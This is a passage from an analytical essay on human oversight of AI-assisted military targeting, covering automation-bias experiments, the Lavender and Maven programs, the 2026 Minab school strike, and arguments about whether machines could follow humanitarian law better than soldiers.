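Assaad and Dorsey (2025) argue in *Designing Lawful Military AI* that the usual legal review of new weapons misses a problem created by speed and volume. The review examines what a system can do, but the danger often comes from how many targets staff process with it. A system's use can also change after the review. Maven, for example, began as a tool for analysing video, and operators later found it useful for targeting.

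A commander may find it harder to check a model's reasons for a recommendation than an analyst's. An analyst who thinks the warehouse holds rockets can say which night's images show the lorries, and the commander can ask to see them. A model trained on thousands of examples may give only a score, which could be based on the telephone call or on a resemblance to other warehouses. Assaad and Dorsey consider models ill-suited to military decisions if nobody can question their reasoning. Adding an explanation may not help. Kahn and colleagues note that explanations that are too simple or too demanding can make misplaced trust more likely, especially among people who know little about AI.

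### An interface tuned until operators agree

Suppose the operator has plenty of time and the software explains itself well. Davidovic (2022), in *What’s Wrong with Wanting a “Human in the Loop”?*, argues that human control may still be an illusion, because of the way developers test such systems. Jovana Davidovic is a philosopher at the University of Iowa. The argument runs as follows:

1. Armies test a weapon that needs an operator together with trained operators, since that is how they will use it.
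2. If the operators keep rejecting correct recommendations, the person and the software together perform badly, even if the software alone does well.
3. The developers find out what put the operators off and change the display or the training.
4. They repeat this until the operators reach the right answer often enough.
5. By the time the army fields the system, the developers have shaped what operators see so that they will tend to accept the machine's judgement.

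Davidovic imagines a program that recognises legitimate targets better than people do. In testing, operators distrust it when the target is next to something that looks like a school bus but isn't one, or when lights flash in a corner of the screen. The developers remove this misleading information from the display, and the operators then correctly accept the program's recommendations. The army now has a more accurate system, but its operators can no longer see what made them hesitate.

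Someone could defend this as good design, since the object was not a school bus and hesitating would have let a real target escape. Developers also want operators to reject bad recommendations, and they could put some into the tests on purpose.

The objection is sound, but a test score can still improve when a change to the display leads to more wrong strikes. In an invented example, the software makes 1,000 test recommendations, of which 950 are right and 50 wrong. With the first display, operators reject 50 of the right ones and catch 25 of the wrong ones, so they make 75 mistakes. With a cleaner display, they accept everything and make 50 mistakes. The score has improved, but the number of wrong strikes has doubled from 25 to 50. As the software gets better, right recommendations make up more of the test, so the score increasingly favours a display that encourages agreement. Developers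 can avoid this by giving wrong strikes more weight than missed targets, but somebody has to decide how much more.

Davidovic does not oppose AI in weapons. Where a weapon works better without a person approving each target, Davidovic sees no good safety reason to require that approval. Davidovic also thinks it makes little moral difference whether an operator picks one target or defines a group of them, if the information is equally good. Davidovic worries more about human control that exists only in appearance, because it distracts from better safeguards, including not using AI for some purposes.

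### Friendly or enemy aircraft?

*Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (Horowitz and Kahn, 2023; published in a journal in 2024) reports the largest experiment on this question. It surveyed about 9,000 adults in Australia, Britain, China, France, Japan, Russia, South Korea, Sweden and the United States. Each person had to identify an aircraft as their own country's or an enemy's, using features such as the shape of the wings and tail.

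After five practice rounds with feedback, people completed ten real ones, with ten seconds to answer in some and seven in others. Some pictures hid one of the features completely. After answering, most people received advice from a "team member" and could change their answer. The researchers randomly varied whether the adviser was an AI or a human analyst, whether it had had "extensive testing and training" or was still in training, and whether the advice was right.

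When given advice, people changed their answer in 23 per cent of rounds. A well-tested human analyst was the most persuasive adviser, but when the adviser was still in training, people listened more to an AI than to a human. People who had done well in practice were less easily swayed.

How often people changed their answer after AI advice depended on how much they knew about AI. Those with the least knowledge and experience of it did so about 20 per cent of the time, compared with 25 per cent for those with a moderate background and 16 per cent for those with the most. Horowitz and Kahn interpret this as a version of the Dunning-Kruger effect, in which people who know a little about a subject overrate how much they understand.

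Changing an answer was sometimes correct, because the advice was sometimes right. Participants averaged 2.65 correct answers out of five in practice, barely better than a coin toss, and people who can't tell the aircraft apart have good reason to take advice. The 23 per cent therefore measures the advice's influence, not automation bias as such. Knowing about AI seemed to help people judge when to follow the advice. Among those who had done badly in practice, the share of changes that were correct rose from about 50 to nearly 70 per cent as their background in AI increased.

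### The West Point cadets

In May 2025 Kahn and colleagues gave the same task to 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy. They compared the cadets with 702 people from the earlier survey who were 25 or younger and had been to university. To see who had followed bad advice, they looked only at the easier rounds, in which a careful person could check the answer against the guide.

| | West Point cadets | Matched public |
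|---|---|---|
| Correct answers in practice | 77% | 52% |
| Easier rounds with AI advice | 516 | 1,592 |
| Switched to a wrong answer on AI advice | 3.9% | 9.0% |
| The same, as a share of rounds with wrong advice (adjusted) | 8.3% | 18.2% |
| Did not switch after right AI advice | 44.4% | 45.1% |

The headline figures of 3.9 and 9.0 per cent make both groups look better than they were, because they seem to be shares of all the easier rounds with AI advice. In about half of those rounds the advice was right, so there was no wrong advice to follow. When Kahn and colleagues counted only the rounds with wrong advice, and adjusted for factors such as practice scores, the cadets followed it about one time in twelve, still less than half as often as the public, who followed it nearly one time in five.

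The last row shows the study's measure of algorithm aversion, the tendency to reject a machine's advice when it is right. Kahn and colleagues conclude that both groups rejected right advice in about 45 per cent of trials, far more often than they accepted wrong advice. But that figure also seems to be a share of all rounds, and it counts anyone who kept their first answer as having rejected the advice. If about half the advice the cadets received was right, they kept their answer in nearly nine out of ten of the rounds with right advice, and most of them probably did so because it was already correct. Kahn and colleagues admit that they cannot separate distrust of the machine from confidence in one's own first answer.

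Civilian work provides firmer evidence of algorithm aversion. In a study described by the MIT Initiative on the Digital Economy, fact-checkers who could see an AI's score did worse than the AI would have alone. They sometimes overruled it even when it rated a statement 95 per cent likely to be true.

It is unclear why the cadets were better at resisting wrong advice. Kahn and colleagues suggest, without claiming proof, that education helped, since West Point teaches all cadets about AI. The cadets were also much better at the task, although they still resisted wrong advice better after the adjustment for practice scores. They answered in 2025, when chatbots were familiar, whereas the public answered in 2022. Fewer than half of the 529 cadets invited took part, and those who did earned a small bonus in their course. Cadets changed their answer nearly twice as often when the adviser had been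 extensively tested as when it had not, and cared little whether it was a human or a machine, which suggests good judgement.

The 8.3 per cent is not a reliable estimate of how often officers approve bad targets. Nobody was shooting at the cadets, no one died if they were wrong, and no superior was asking them for more targets. They were about 22 years old, while the people who approve air strikes are usually much older and have seen combat. Anyone could also check the cadets' answers about the aircraft, whereas the commander cannot see what is inside the warehouse.

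The cadets also had to commit to an answer before they saw the AI's advice, but a commander usually sees the recommendation first and forms an opinion afterwards, which probably makes agreement easier. The study did not count it as automation bias when the AI agreed with a cadet's wrong first answer, because the cadet had not switched. In a real strike, a program that confirms a mistake the staff have already made could be the most dangerous case. The Air Force blamed the 2021 Kabul drone strike partly on confirmation bias.

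Still, this is direct evidence about future officers, and it suggests that automation bias is not a fixed feature of the human mind. It is less informative about institutions. Kahn and colleagues point out that if standing procedures required soldiers to trust software more than its accuracy warranted, the harm would come from those procedures rather than from anyone's bias.

### The *Vincennes* and the Patriots

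People made opposite mistakes in two air-defence disasters. On 3 July 1988, the American cruiser *Vincennes* was fighting Iranian gunboats in the Persian Gulf when an aircraft took off from Bandar Abbas, an airport used by both airliners and fighters. The crew decided it was an F-14 fighter descending to attack them. Within about seven minutes of take-off, the captain, Will Rogers, had approved the attack and the ship had fired two missiles. They destroyed Iran Air Flight 655, which was on its scheduled route to Dubai, and killed all 290 people on board.

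According to the Navy's inquiry, recordings from the ship's Aegis combat system showed the aircraft climbing steadily and sending a civilian identification code, while crew members told Rogers that it was descending and sending a military one. The system did not label the aircraft an airliner. The crew had to work that out from numbers on their displays during a gun battle, and they saw what they expected to see. Kahn and colleagues therefore put it a little too strongly when they write that the system correctly identified the aircraft as an airliner and that the crew rejected this. David Carlson, who commanded a frigate nearby, followed the same aircraft and concluded that it was no threat.

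During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, American Patriot missile batteries made the reverse mistake twice. In March, a Patriot's computer classified a British Tornado returning to Kuwait as an enemy missile. The Tornado's identification signal was apparently not working, and the battery's crew, trained to react fast and trust the system, had about a minute to decide. They fired, killing both airmen. In April, another Patriot shot down an American F/A-18 that the system had classified as a ballistic missile, killing the pilot.

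Horowitz and Kahn attribute the Patriot deaths to both human and machine failures, made worse by an established practice of defaulting to the automated settings. *AI Safety and Automation Bias* (Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita, 2024) includes a case study of Army and Navy air-defence incidents and recommends training, better design and better procedures to reduce automation bias.

If the *Vincennes* crew had trusted their instruments more, 290 people might have lived, but the two British airmen might have lived if the Patriot crew had trusted theirs less. Telling operators to trust the machine more or less therefore only exchanges one kind of error for the other, unless they have some way to tell, within a minute or so, whether the machine is right this time.

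### Conflicting accounts of Lavender

Israel's army has used several programs to find targets in Gaza. One, the Gospel, proposes targets so fast that Israeli officers compared it to a "mass assassination factory", Airwars reports. Another, Lavender, rates how likely a person is to belong to Hamas or another armed group.

Most of what the public knows about Lavender comes from an April 2024 investigation by the Israeli journalist Yuval Abraham in +972 Magazine, which relied on six anonymous Israeli intelligence officers. By their account, Lavender at one stage marked as many as 37,000 Palestinians as suspected militants. Staff checked a sample of several hundred names and found that about 90 per cent belonged to an armed group. The army then let officers act on the list without examining the evidence behind each name, and a reviewer mainly confirmed that the target was a man. One officer spent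 about 20 seconds on each target and felt he had "zero added-value as a human, apart from being a stamp of approval".

At 20 seconds a name, one officer could review all 37,000 names in about 206 hours, or five working weeks. If one name in ten was wrong, the list would have included about 3,700 people who did not belong to any armed group. Both estimates depend on the accuracy of the officers' figures, and the error rate may not apply to the list at its longest.

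The army denied the central claim. It said it does not use an AI system to identify terrorists or predict whether someone is one, and that Lavender is a database for cross-referencing intelligence. It added that its rules require analysts to examine independently whether each target is lawful.

In December 2024 the Washington Post published a longer investigation of the army's use of AI. Drawing on it, Kahn and colleagues think the early reports that reviewers had only seconds were probably wrong. They attribute Lavender's results to the level of confidence that commanders had chosen to accept, and therefore to the rules of engagement rather than rushed reviews.

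No outsider has been able to inspect the system. The officers may have wanted to ease their consciences or shift blame onto a machine, and the army had obvious reasons to deny their story. The rule the army cites, that analysts must examine each target, does not show how long they spent doing it.

The accounts agree more than they seem to about who made the important choice. A program that scores people is no use until somebody picks a cut-off, and a lower cut-off adds more names to the list and more mistakes. If commanders chose the cut-off, as Kahn and colleagues believe, then humans did decide how many innocent people they were willing to have on the list. But they made that decision once, for everybody. The officer who later approved an attack on one man had little left to decide unless there was time to look into the man's case. An army could therefore truthfully say that humans remained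 in control even if that officer felt like a rubber stamp.

### Civilian deaths after Maven reached Somalia

Few figures exist on what happens to civilians when an army starts using such software. In *Maven's dawn*, written for Airwars, Shabibi (2026) tried to provide some by studying Somalia, where American forces introduced Maven in December 2017. American special forces and drones had been attacking the armed group Al-Shabaab there for years, and Maven's developers had trained its first models on thousands of hours of drone footage from the country.

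Bot Mutiny's *Project Maven AI Rollout in Somalia Was Followed by a Threefold Rise* (2026) reports the number of alleged American strikes and minimum figures for deaths.

| | Two years before Maven | Two years after |
|---|---|---|
| Alleged American strikes | 64 | 153 |
| Civilians killed, at least | 25 | 79 |
| Strikes reported to have killed or injured civilians | about 1 in 7 | more than 1 in 5 |

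Most of the rise in civilian deaths came from the larger number of strikes. At the earlier average of 0.39 deaths per strike, 153 strikes would have killed about 60 civilians, so the additional strikes account for roughly 35 of the 54 extra deaths. The other 19 or so reflect an increase in the average to 0.52. With totals this small, a few unusually deadly strikes could account for much of that increase.

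This evidence is not enough to blame Maven. In March 2017 President Trump had declared part of Somalia an "area of active hostilities". Until then, American forces needed near certainty that the target was present and that no civilians would be harmed. The new rules were looser and let lower-ranking officers approve strikes. The Intercept (2025) had already linked a tripling of attacks in Somalia to the relaxed rules, without mentioning Maven. The military also relied more on private contractors during the same period.

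Separating these causes would require knowing which strikes used the software, which the Pentagon rarely discloses and may not know. In February 2024, a US strike in Iraq killed Abdul-Rahman al-Rawi, a 20-year-old student. A senior official said at the time that machine learning had helped find the targets in that night's operation. When Airwars asked the US military about the strike, a spokesperson first said there was no indication that anyone had used AI in the targeting, and then that the military had "no way of knowing" whether this was one of the strikes the official meant.

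Shabibi's more careful conclusion, that the Somali figures don't show AI reducing harm as its advocates promised, is fair. The figures would also fit a situation in which Maven made each strike slightly safer while the looser rules made strikes more dangerous. But faster targeting was one of Maven's purposes, and if it helped the military carry out more strikes, it could have increased civilian deaths without making any single decision worse.

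A 2019 raid in Syria illustrates how software and a person can combine in an attack. That October, American special forces raided the compound of the Islamic State leader Abu Bakr al-Baghdadi near the village of Barisha. Maven detected a vehicle that human observers had missed, Shabibi reports, and the ground commander called in an attack on it. A man named Barakat later told the American broadcaster NPR that he and two friends had been driving home from work at an olive press. His friends died and he lost an arm. The US military rejected his claim.

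The software correctly detected a vehicle. The commander had to decide whether the people in it were a threat, at night, during a raid, and if Barakat's account is true, he got it wrong. So the commander made a real decision, but he would not have had to make it if the software had not flagged the vehicle.

### How many wrong strikes get past the reviewer?

When software recommends targets, how many wrong ones are approved depends on the person who checks. Suppose, using invented numbers, that software recommends 1,000 targets and 100 of them are wrong. Reviewers approve all 900 correct recommendations and reject some of the wrong ones.

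| Wrong recommendations caught | Wrong strikes that go ahead | Share of all strikes that are wrong |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 80 | 8.2% |
| 50% | 50 | 5.3% |
| 90% | 10 | 1.1% |

All three armies could say that a human had approved every strike, yet the first would carry out eight times as many wrong strikes as the third.

Careful checking takes time. One person can review 1,000 targets in under six hours at 20 seconds each, but needs 500 hours at half an hour each. An army that bought the software for its speed will be reluctant to allow that much time. Reviewers who are suspicious enough to catch 90 per cent of the mistaken targets will probably also reject some valid ones, and commanders are likely to notice those rejections sooner than they notice civilian deaths.

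Even excellent reviewers can let through more wrong strikes when software increases the number of targets. If the army can consider 10,000 targets in the time it used to take for 1,000, and a tenth are still wrong, reviewers who catch 90 per cent of the errors will let through 100 wrong strikes. That is more than the careless reviewers let through when there were only 1,000 targets.

Better software can make up for careless reviewers, though. If only 10 recommendations in 1,000 were wrong, reviewers who caught a fifth of them would let through eight, slightly fewer than the best reviewers let through with the worse program. This is the strongest point in favour of Santoro's view that armies should put their effort into design.

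This argument holds only for mistakes that testing can reveal. A program trained and tested on the same old images will score well on the warehouse even though the rockets are gone. A reviewer who looks only at those images will agree with the program, no matter how long the review takes.

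## What did human approval do in the strike on the school at Minab?

On 28 February 2026, the first day of the American and Israeli war against Iran, missiles hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh primary school in Minab, a town in southern Iran. The school stood beside a naval base of the Islamic Revolutionary Guard Corps (IRGC), a branch of Iran's armed forces, and had once been part of the base. American intelligence records apparently still listed the building as military about ten years after it had become a school.

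Satellite images, video and missile fragments show fairly clearly what happened on the ground. Nearly everything known about the decision comes from officials who spoke anonymously about an inquiry that the Pentagon has not published.

### The attack and its victims

Orenstein's *When Intelligence Fails*, published by Just Security in March 2026, puts the attack between about 10 and 10.45 a.m., when 170 to 264 pupils were present. Most were girls aged 7 to 12.

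President Trump told reporters on 7 March that the strike was "done by Iran". The next day the research group Bellingcat authenticated a video of a Tomahawk, an American cruise missile, hitting the area next to the school, and Iranian state media later showed fragments of a Tomahawk, as ProPublica reported. The United States is the only party to the war known to have Tomahawks. By 11 March a preliminary military inquiry had concluded that American forces were responsible, two officials told The Intercept for *Pentagon Report* (2026). Nobody outside the administration now seems to doubt that American forces were responsible. As of June, however, the United States had said only that the attack "correlated" with its strikes on the base, according to Airwars (2026).

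Accounts differ on the number of missiles. The UN's fact-finding mission on Iran counted two, Airwars at least two, and Orenstein three. Orenstein also describes an interval between them. After the first explosion, the principal reportedly moved the surviving pupils to a prayer room and called their parents, and the second missile then hit that room. Someone watching the strike might have been able to call off the remaining missiles, but it is unclear whether anyone was watching or whether all the missiles were already in the air.

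The best-documented death toll is 157. Airwars identified victims by name, rebuilt family trees to link siblings and parents, and counted at least 157 dead and 95 wounded. The UN mission also reported 157 dead, 123 of them children, according to EconoTimes. Opinio Juris' *The Iran IIFFM’s Unconvincing War Crimes Analysis* (2026) reports at least 156 civilian deaths.

Most earlier death tolls were higher. In March, an NPR story carried by Michigan Public (2026) reported at least 165 civilians dead, and The Intercept reported at least 175 people dead. *Deadly Iran school strike casts shadow over Pentagon's AI targeting push* (Livingstone, 2026) cited UN and Iranian officials for at least 168 dead, more than 100 of them under 12. A UN communication in July also mentioned at least 168 but didn't present that as a final count. According to Egypt Independent, Iranian state media counted 182 dead,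 made up of 168 children and 14 adults. Since 168 appears both as the total and as the number of children, one of these figures may be a mistaken copy of the other.

### How a school became a target

Anyone with access to satellite images could see that the building had changed. A wall separating it from the base appeared between 2013 and 2016, according to an Amnesty International analysis that Livingstone cites. According to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026), the separate entrances date from between mid-2015 and early 2016, and Google Earth shows an outdoor play area as early as 2017. Orenstein adds that the watchtowers were gone, the asphalt had a sports field painted on it, the walls were painted blue and pink, and the school had had an online presence for years.

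Much less is known for certain about what happened inside the American armed forces. In March, officials told reporters that the Defense Intelligence Agency still listed the building as part of the base. Officers at Central Command reportedly produced the coordinates from the agency's data without checking it against current images. The New York Times (2026) also reported that Iran's navy had not been a top priority for the agency, which concentrated on Iran's missiles and on countries such as China and North Korea. That might explain why nobody had corrected the listing.

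In July CNN reported that military personnel had ignored warnings about old data in the target database, according to Sgourdou (2026) in HuffPost Greece. It isn't clear that anyone received a warning that this particular building was a school, which would have been more serious than a warning that the database was out of date.

The fullest account of what happened next is a Bloomberg investigation from September, which relied on people involved in the Pentagon's internal review. According to EconoTimes's summary of the investigation, the Maven Smart System recommended the school as one of the sites to attack on the first day. Some Central Command staff trusted the software's recommendations too much, and it had shortened work on the list of proposed targets from hours to minutes. Specialists in civilian harm, whose numbers the Pentagon had cut, did not assess the site.

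These sources were well placed to know, but they may have had reasons to stress some causes over others. Blaming the software or the staff cuts, for example, takes some attention away from the officers who approved the list.

According to Völkerrechtsblog, a German blog on international law, the early internal findings that officials described in March denied that technology had caused the misidentification and called it a "common – but sometimes devastating – human error in wartime". Bloomberg's sources later listed reliance on AI as one cause among several. Both accounts could be right, because the label was wrong long before Maven used it. Orenstein suggests that software of this kind may have passed the old error on to the planners while giving it "a false aura of analytical confidence". Opinio Juris' *AI-Enabled Targeting and the Structural Strain on International Humanitarian Law* (2026)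 similarly argues that AI amplifies existing failures. The headline of Erfan (2026), *Pentagon Blames AI for Strike on Iranian School That Killed 123 Children*, therefore goes too far, because Bloomberg's sources also named other causes and the Pentagon itself has published no finding.

Palantir, which makes Maven, says there is no evidence that its software was at fault, Outlook India reported in September in *Outdated Intelligence, Stale Imagery*. That may be true in a narrow sense, since a program that passes on a wrong label is working as designed. But if Maven recommended a building without showing how old the evidence was, its users were less likely to notice the problem. Nobody has said publicly whether this happened.

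People have also made this mistake without AI. In 1999 American aircraft bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade and killed three people, reportedly because planners had relied on an outdated map. An intelligence officer had doubted the target, but the attack went ahead.

### Who approved the attack?

No public account seems to give the name or rank of the person who approved the strike on the school. David Petraeus said at a conference in October that AI had helped with the targeting but that he believed a person had made the final decision. Petraeus ran Central Command from 2008 to 2010, so he knows how such approvals work, but he had long since retired and was giving his own assessment. Bloomberg likewise describes Maven as informing a human decision and does not report that the software ordered or carried out the attack.

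A human probably did approve the strike, but it is unclear whether that person considered the building on its own or approved a long list that included it. A commander who signs off on a list of several hundred targets has formally approved each one but exercised little judgment about it. It is also unclear whether the file contained a picture of the building and, if so, what year the picture was from.

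Orenstein notes that American doctrine places a military lawyer at each level of the targeting process, but a lawyer who reviewed the strike using the old label would have had no reason to object.

If the reporting is right, the approver's character may have made no difference either. The file would have shown a building on a hostile naval base, perhaps with no predicted civilian deaths. Even the most humane officer in Central Command, with an excellent grasp of the law and the freedom to refuse, would have approved the strike on that basis. The problem is the same as in the invented case of the warehouse and the displaced family, except that the information was about ten years out of date instead of a week. Human approval could have saved the children only if the approver, or someone earlier in the process, had asked when anyone had last looked at the building.

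### How much time was there?

American forces reportedly used Maven together with Anthropic's model Claude to carry out more than 1,000 strikes in the first 24 hours, according to *AI, international law, and the Minab test*. The New York Times reported that Claude does not directly create targets but works with Maven and other software to identify points of interest. Claude's role in the school strike, if any, is unknown.

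The time available to review each target depends heavily on how many reviewers there were and when they started. The figures below assume exactly 1,000 targets, each reviewed by one person.

| Assumption | Time per target |
|---|---|
| One reviewer working for 24 hours without a break | 86 seconds |
| 20 reviewers in parallel, all working for 24 hours | 29 minutes |
| 20 reviewers in parallel, each working one eight-hour shift | Just under 10 minutes |
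| 20 reviewers working eight hours a day for the four weeks before the war | About 4.5 hours |

The first row, in which a single commander insists on personally approving every strike on the day, probably doesn't describe Minab well. The school was a fixed building and the missiles struck on the first morning, so staff almost certainly chose it before the war began. Newswav's *Old intelligence and AI?*, drawing on the Washington Post, reports that officials had been developing potential targets in Iran for several years. They also reportedly added hundreds of locations in the weeks before the attack, so there were many more targets to review. It is unclear whether the school was one of those added.

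Outsiders can't tell how rushed the review was without knowing how many reviewers there were and when they worked. Even with those figures, the average time per target could overstate the time spent on the school. Reviewers tend to spend longer on targets that look difficult, and a building long labeled as military and next to a naval base would have looked easy.

The missing check would also have taken fairly little time. Spending ten minutes on a recent image of each of 1,000 targets would take about 167 hours, which 21 analysts could do in a day. Ten minutes would not be enough for every building, and a school is easier to recognise from above when you already know that it is one, but a painted sports field and a play area are unusual for a naval base. A shortage of time doesn't seem enough to explain why the check was missed, at least for a target that staff could choose in advance.

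### Was it an honest mistake, and does that matter?

Lawfare reports that administration officials responded that the United States would not "deliberately target" a school, and that Senator John Kennedy, a Republican, apologised for the strike as a mistake. At a briefing in March, Hegseth alleged that schools in Iran were being used for attacks. Even if some were, that would not have made this one a lawful target, and the preliminary findings attributed the strike to old intelligence rather than to anything Iran was doing in the building.

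Lawyers disagree about whether an honest mistake can break the rule of distinction. Opinio Juris' *The Iranian School Strike* (2026) considers a breach doubtful if planners believed in good faith that the building was part of the IRGC compound. Orenstein argues that the attack was on its face a violation because the building was in fact civilian. Orenstein adds that the American view allows for a good-faith belief, but only if it is reasonable.

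The law also presumes that a school is civilian in cases of doubt. That presumption may have had no effect at Minab, because an officer who sees only a military label has no doubt about the target.

The stronger legal criticism concerns precautions. Orenstein argues that relying on very old data is hard to reconcile with the duty to do everything feasible to verify a target, given that this target was a fixed building and unclassified images showed its civilian use. Failing to check would itself be a violation, even if the mistake about the school was sincere. Völkerrechtsblog warns against separating the human error from the AI system, because such systems shape how people process intelligence and make decisions.

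On the facts published so far, the checks seem to have been inadequate. Officers at Central Command cannot personally re-examine every label that an intelligence agency gives them, particularly in a campaign this large, and under the law they are judged on the information reasonably available. But anyone with an internet connection could have found the information about the school. Although waiting might have lost the planners the advantage of surprise, the United States and Israel chose the day the war began, so they created much of the time pressure themselves.

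A war crime is harder to establish. The treaty of the International Criminal Court, which the United States has not joined, makes it a crime to intentionally attack civilian objects. Orenstein thinks a targeting error falls well short of that crime if nobody in the process knew the building was a school. Convicting a commander for failing to control subordinates would also be difficult without evidence that someone had specifically warned them about the label. Orenstein wrote in March, before CNN reported the ignored warnings, so whether a war crime can be established now depends largely on what those warnings said and who received them.

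The UN mission went further in September and found reasonable grounds to believe that the United States had committed a war crime, but accounts differ on which one. EconoTimes quotes the mission as referring to "making a civilian object the object of an attack", which involves aiming at the school. The passage that Opinio Juris reproduces concerns "launching an indiscriminate attack", an attack that the attacker does not or cannot direct at a specific military target. The mission may have made both findings, but each has a difficulty. An attacker who mistook the school for a naval building did not mean to hit a civilian object, and a cruise missile aimed at one chosen building is not an obvious example of an indiscriminate attack.

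The Opinio Juris article calls the mission's war-crimes analysis unconvincing, although its author has no doubt that the United States, Israel and Iran all committed war crimes elsewhere in the conflict. Rona (2026), in *Parsing the UN Fact-Finding Mission’s Report on U.S. Strikes in Iran*, also thinks the mission could have said more to make its case. The United States did not answer the mission's requests for information, and the mission's standard of "reasonable grounds" is much lower than the one a criminal court would apply. The mission's finding is a serious reason to investigate further but would not be enough for a conviction.

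Orenstein considers dereliction of duty under American military law a more realistic charge. Prosecutors would have to prove that a particular service member had a duty, knew or should have known of it, and failed to perform it, at least through negligence. The charge applies only to people in uniform, so a court martial could not try the person who should have corrected the label if that person was a civilian at an intelligence agency.

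Legal scholars were still studying these questions in November. Amann and Dannenbaum (2026), in *The U.S. Strike on Minab’s Shajareh Tayyebeh Elementary School*, examined whether the evidence showed a violation of international humanitarian law. They left American accountability to a second article, *The United States’ Missile Strike on Minab Elementary School Part II*.

### The inquiry nobody can read

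An official told the Associated Press (2026) that the military had evidence almost immediately that the site of the school had been hit. PressTV's *Pentagon probe finds ‘cascade of preventable failures’ behind US strike on Minab school* (2026) reports that officials involved in the Pentagon's review said the United States knew within hours that it was responsible. PressTV is Iranian state media, but the American agency's report is consistent with its account. If both are right, Trump blamed Iran about a week after the US military had good reason to think otherwise.

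The Pentagon opened its formal investigation in March, and investigators were to interview everyone involved, from planners and commanders to the people who fired the missiles. They submitted their findings to Central Command in April, according to Egypt Independent. An official said the delay since then was due to further examination, which was needed because the failures went back years and involved several layers of possible missteps. The age of the error makes that a plausible reason for taking longer to finish the inquiry, but it is a weaker reason for not disclosing what investigators had already found.

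In an October letter, Representative Jason Crow asked Hegseth for the status of the investigation and a release date by 26 October. Two days later, Bloomberg reported that senior Pentagon officials planned to delay publication until after the midterm elections on 3 November. The Pentagon had still not released the findings by 26 November, according to Newsweek's *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI*.

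Nine months after the strike, the public did not know who had made the final decision, and no one appeared to have faced charges, although a common argument for having a human make that decision is that somebody will have to answer for the result.

The secrecy also makes it hard to judge any changes Central Command has made to its checks since February. Requiring a recent image before anyone approves a fixed target would directly address the reported error. Bringing back specialists to look for civilians near proposed targets would give someone a reason to question a label that everyone else accepts. Telling officers to be more sceptical of Maven would probably help less on its own, because an officer who looked the building up in the intelligence agency's records would have found the same mistake there.

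## Would a machine follow the law better than the human it replaces?

A machine with the same intelligence records would probably have attacked the school in Minab too, so the human failure there does not by itself show that a machine would do better. A fair comparison is between a particular person and a particular system doing the same task in the same place. A recruit who has not slept for two days is a very different decision-maker from a rested commander with a lawyer in the room. A gun that can shoot down missiles over the open sea may be very bad at identifying a gunman in a market.

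In *Beyond the Ban* (2022), Trabucco and Heller proposed a way to compare machines with soldiers. For each rule of IHL, researchers would list the mental tasks that compliance requires. They would then measure how well machines and soldiers perform those tasks today, estimate how much each could improve, and identify the situations in which each would do better.

One example is a civilian truck full of building supplies, parked near enemy forces. To spare it, an attacker must recognise that it is a truck and not a tank, that it is civilian, and that it isn't carrying ammunition. In the other example, women are cutting grass with metal sickles where the enemy has attacked before, and the attacker must not mistake the sickles for rifles or the mowing for trench digging.

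A camera with good software could plausibly tell a truck from a tank better than a tired gunner could. Judging what the truck carries is harder for both. Neither would have an advantage in the warehouse strike, because an overhead camera cannot see through the roof to the family inside.

Trabucco and Heller have not researched this question, but they suspect that machines will eventually do better in at least some situations. They point out how badly soldiers identify targets. In the 1991 Gulf War, friendly fire caused 24 per cent of American casualties and accounted for 27 of the 35 American tanks and fighting vehicles destroyed. But these figures cover only human performance, and in 2003 the software in Patriot batteries made the same kind of mistake, misidentifying friendly aircraft as missiles.

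### Arkin's case for robots

The roboticist Ronald Arkin made the best-known early case for machines. He thought soldiers had a "dismal record" of following the law, and Trabucco and Heller count six reasons he expected robots to do better.

A robot has no instinct for self-preservation, so it can hold its fire and keep looking even if the delay destroys it. It will eventually have better sensors than the human eye, and it can combine information from many sources faster than a person can. It does not hate, panic or tire. Nor is it prone to "scenario fulfilment", in which soldiers who expect a certain enemy disregard whatever doesn't fit. A robot working alongside soldiers could also report their crimes honestly. Arkin argued that using such weapons could become "a moral requirement" if they saved civilian lives.

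Some opponents of autonomous weapons concede part of this argument. Christof Heyns, who wanted a human to decide on each killing, accepted that robots would not act out of revenge, panic or spite. *Warfare* (2026) still lists the absence of fear among their military attractions.

The point about anger is sound, since angry American troops in Iraq were much more likely to mistreat civilians. The point about self-preservation depends on what an army is willing to lose. A commander might sacrifice a cheap drone but would probably want an expensive armoured vehicle to defend itself, and it might then shoot first, much as a frightened soldier does. Software can also make an error similar to scenario fulfilment if it classifies a new scene by its resemblance to old ones. Arkin was describing weapons that engineers might one day build, so his argument is a reason to test such weapons but doesn't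 show how they would perform.

### The soldier that critics imagine

Human Rights Watch gave the example of two children with toy guns who run at a soldier while their frightened mother runs after them. It argued that a human soldier could recognise the mother's fear and the children's game, but a machine could not. Heller accepts that a machine might fail here. He then describes a more realistic soldier, a terrified new recruit who has been awake for 36 hours and has just seen a close friend die. If the boys are fifteen and there is fighting all around, this soldier may well shoot them.

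Heller complains that critics compare real machines with an ideal human who sees accurately, reasons calmly and controls every emotion. He collects dozens of studies to show how far real people fall short of that ideal.

| People tested | Condition | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Students | Held a gun instead of a ball | More likely to think that other people were holding guns |
| American military cadets | First saw pictures of Middle Eastern men in traditional dress | More likely to shoot at a man holding a tool |
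| Police officers | High anxiety | Errors nearly doubled, and they shot almost one surrendering suspect in five |
| Soldiers | 49 minutes of demanding mental work | 16% more likely to shoot wrongly |
| Norwegian cadets | Extreme lack of sleep | 59% were willing to obey an order to shoot at people nobody had identified as combatants |
| Patriot operators | Misleading information came early | More likely to misidentify the aircraft |

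Experience does not seem to reduce bias much. In a study of naval officers who had to judge the threat from approaching aircraft, the experienced officers showed the same biases as the trainees. Heller also cites American and Canadian military reviews that found no reliable way to train such biases out of people. The ethics training in Iraq dealt with deliberate cruelty rather than mistaken perception, so its results don't contradict these findings.

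The studies differ in how well they apply to war. Heller gives no figure for rested Norwegian cadets, so it is unclear how much of the tired cadets' obedience was due to tiredness. Most of the experiments tested people who had seconds to decide whether to fire, while a commander who approves an air strike the day before has more time and is not being shot at.

But some biases also affect decisions at headquarters. Heller borrows an invented case from the RAND Corporation, an American research institute. A commander hears that three enemy officials are in a white jeep with a black roof, finds such a jeep and destroys it. Most cars in the area look like that, and the passengers are civilians. A program that counted white jeeps could have prevented the mistake without choosing a target.

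Together, the evidence is enough to reject the claim that a human is always the safer choice, but we can't tell from it how often a given machine would shoot the boys.

### Certifying the weapon before the battle

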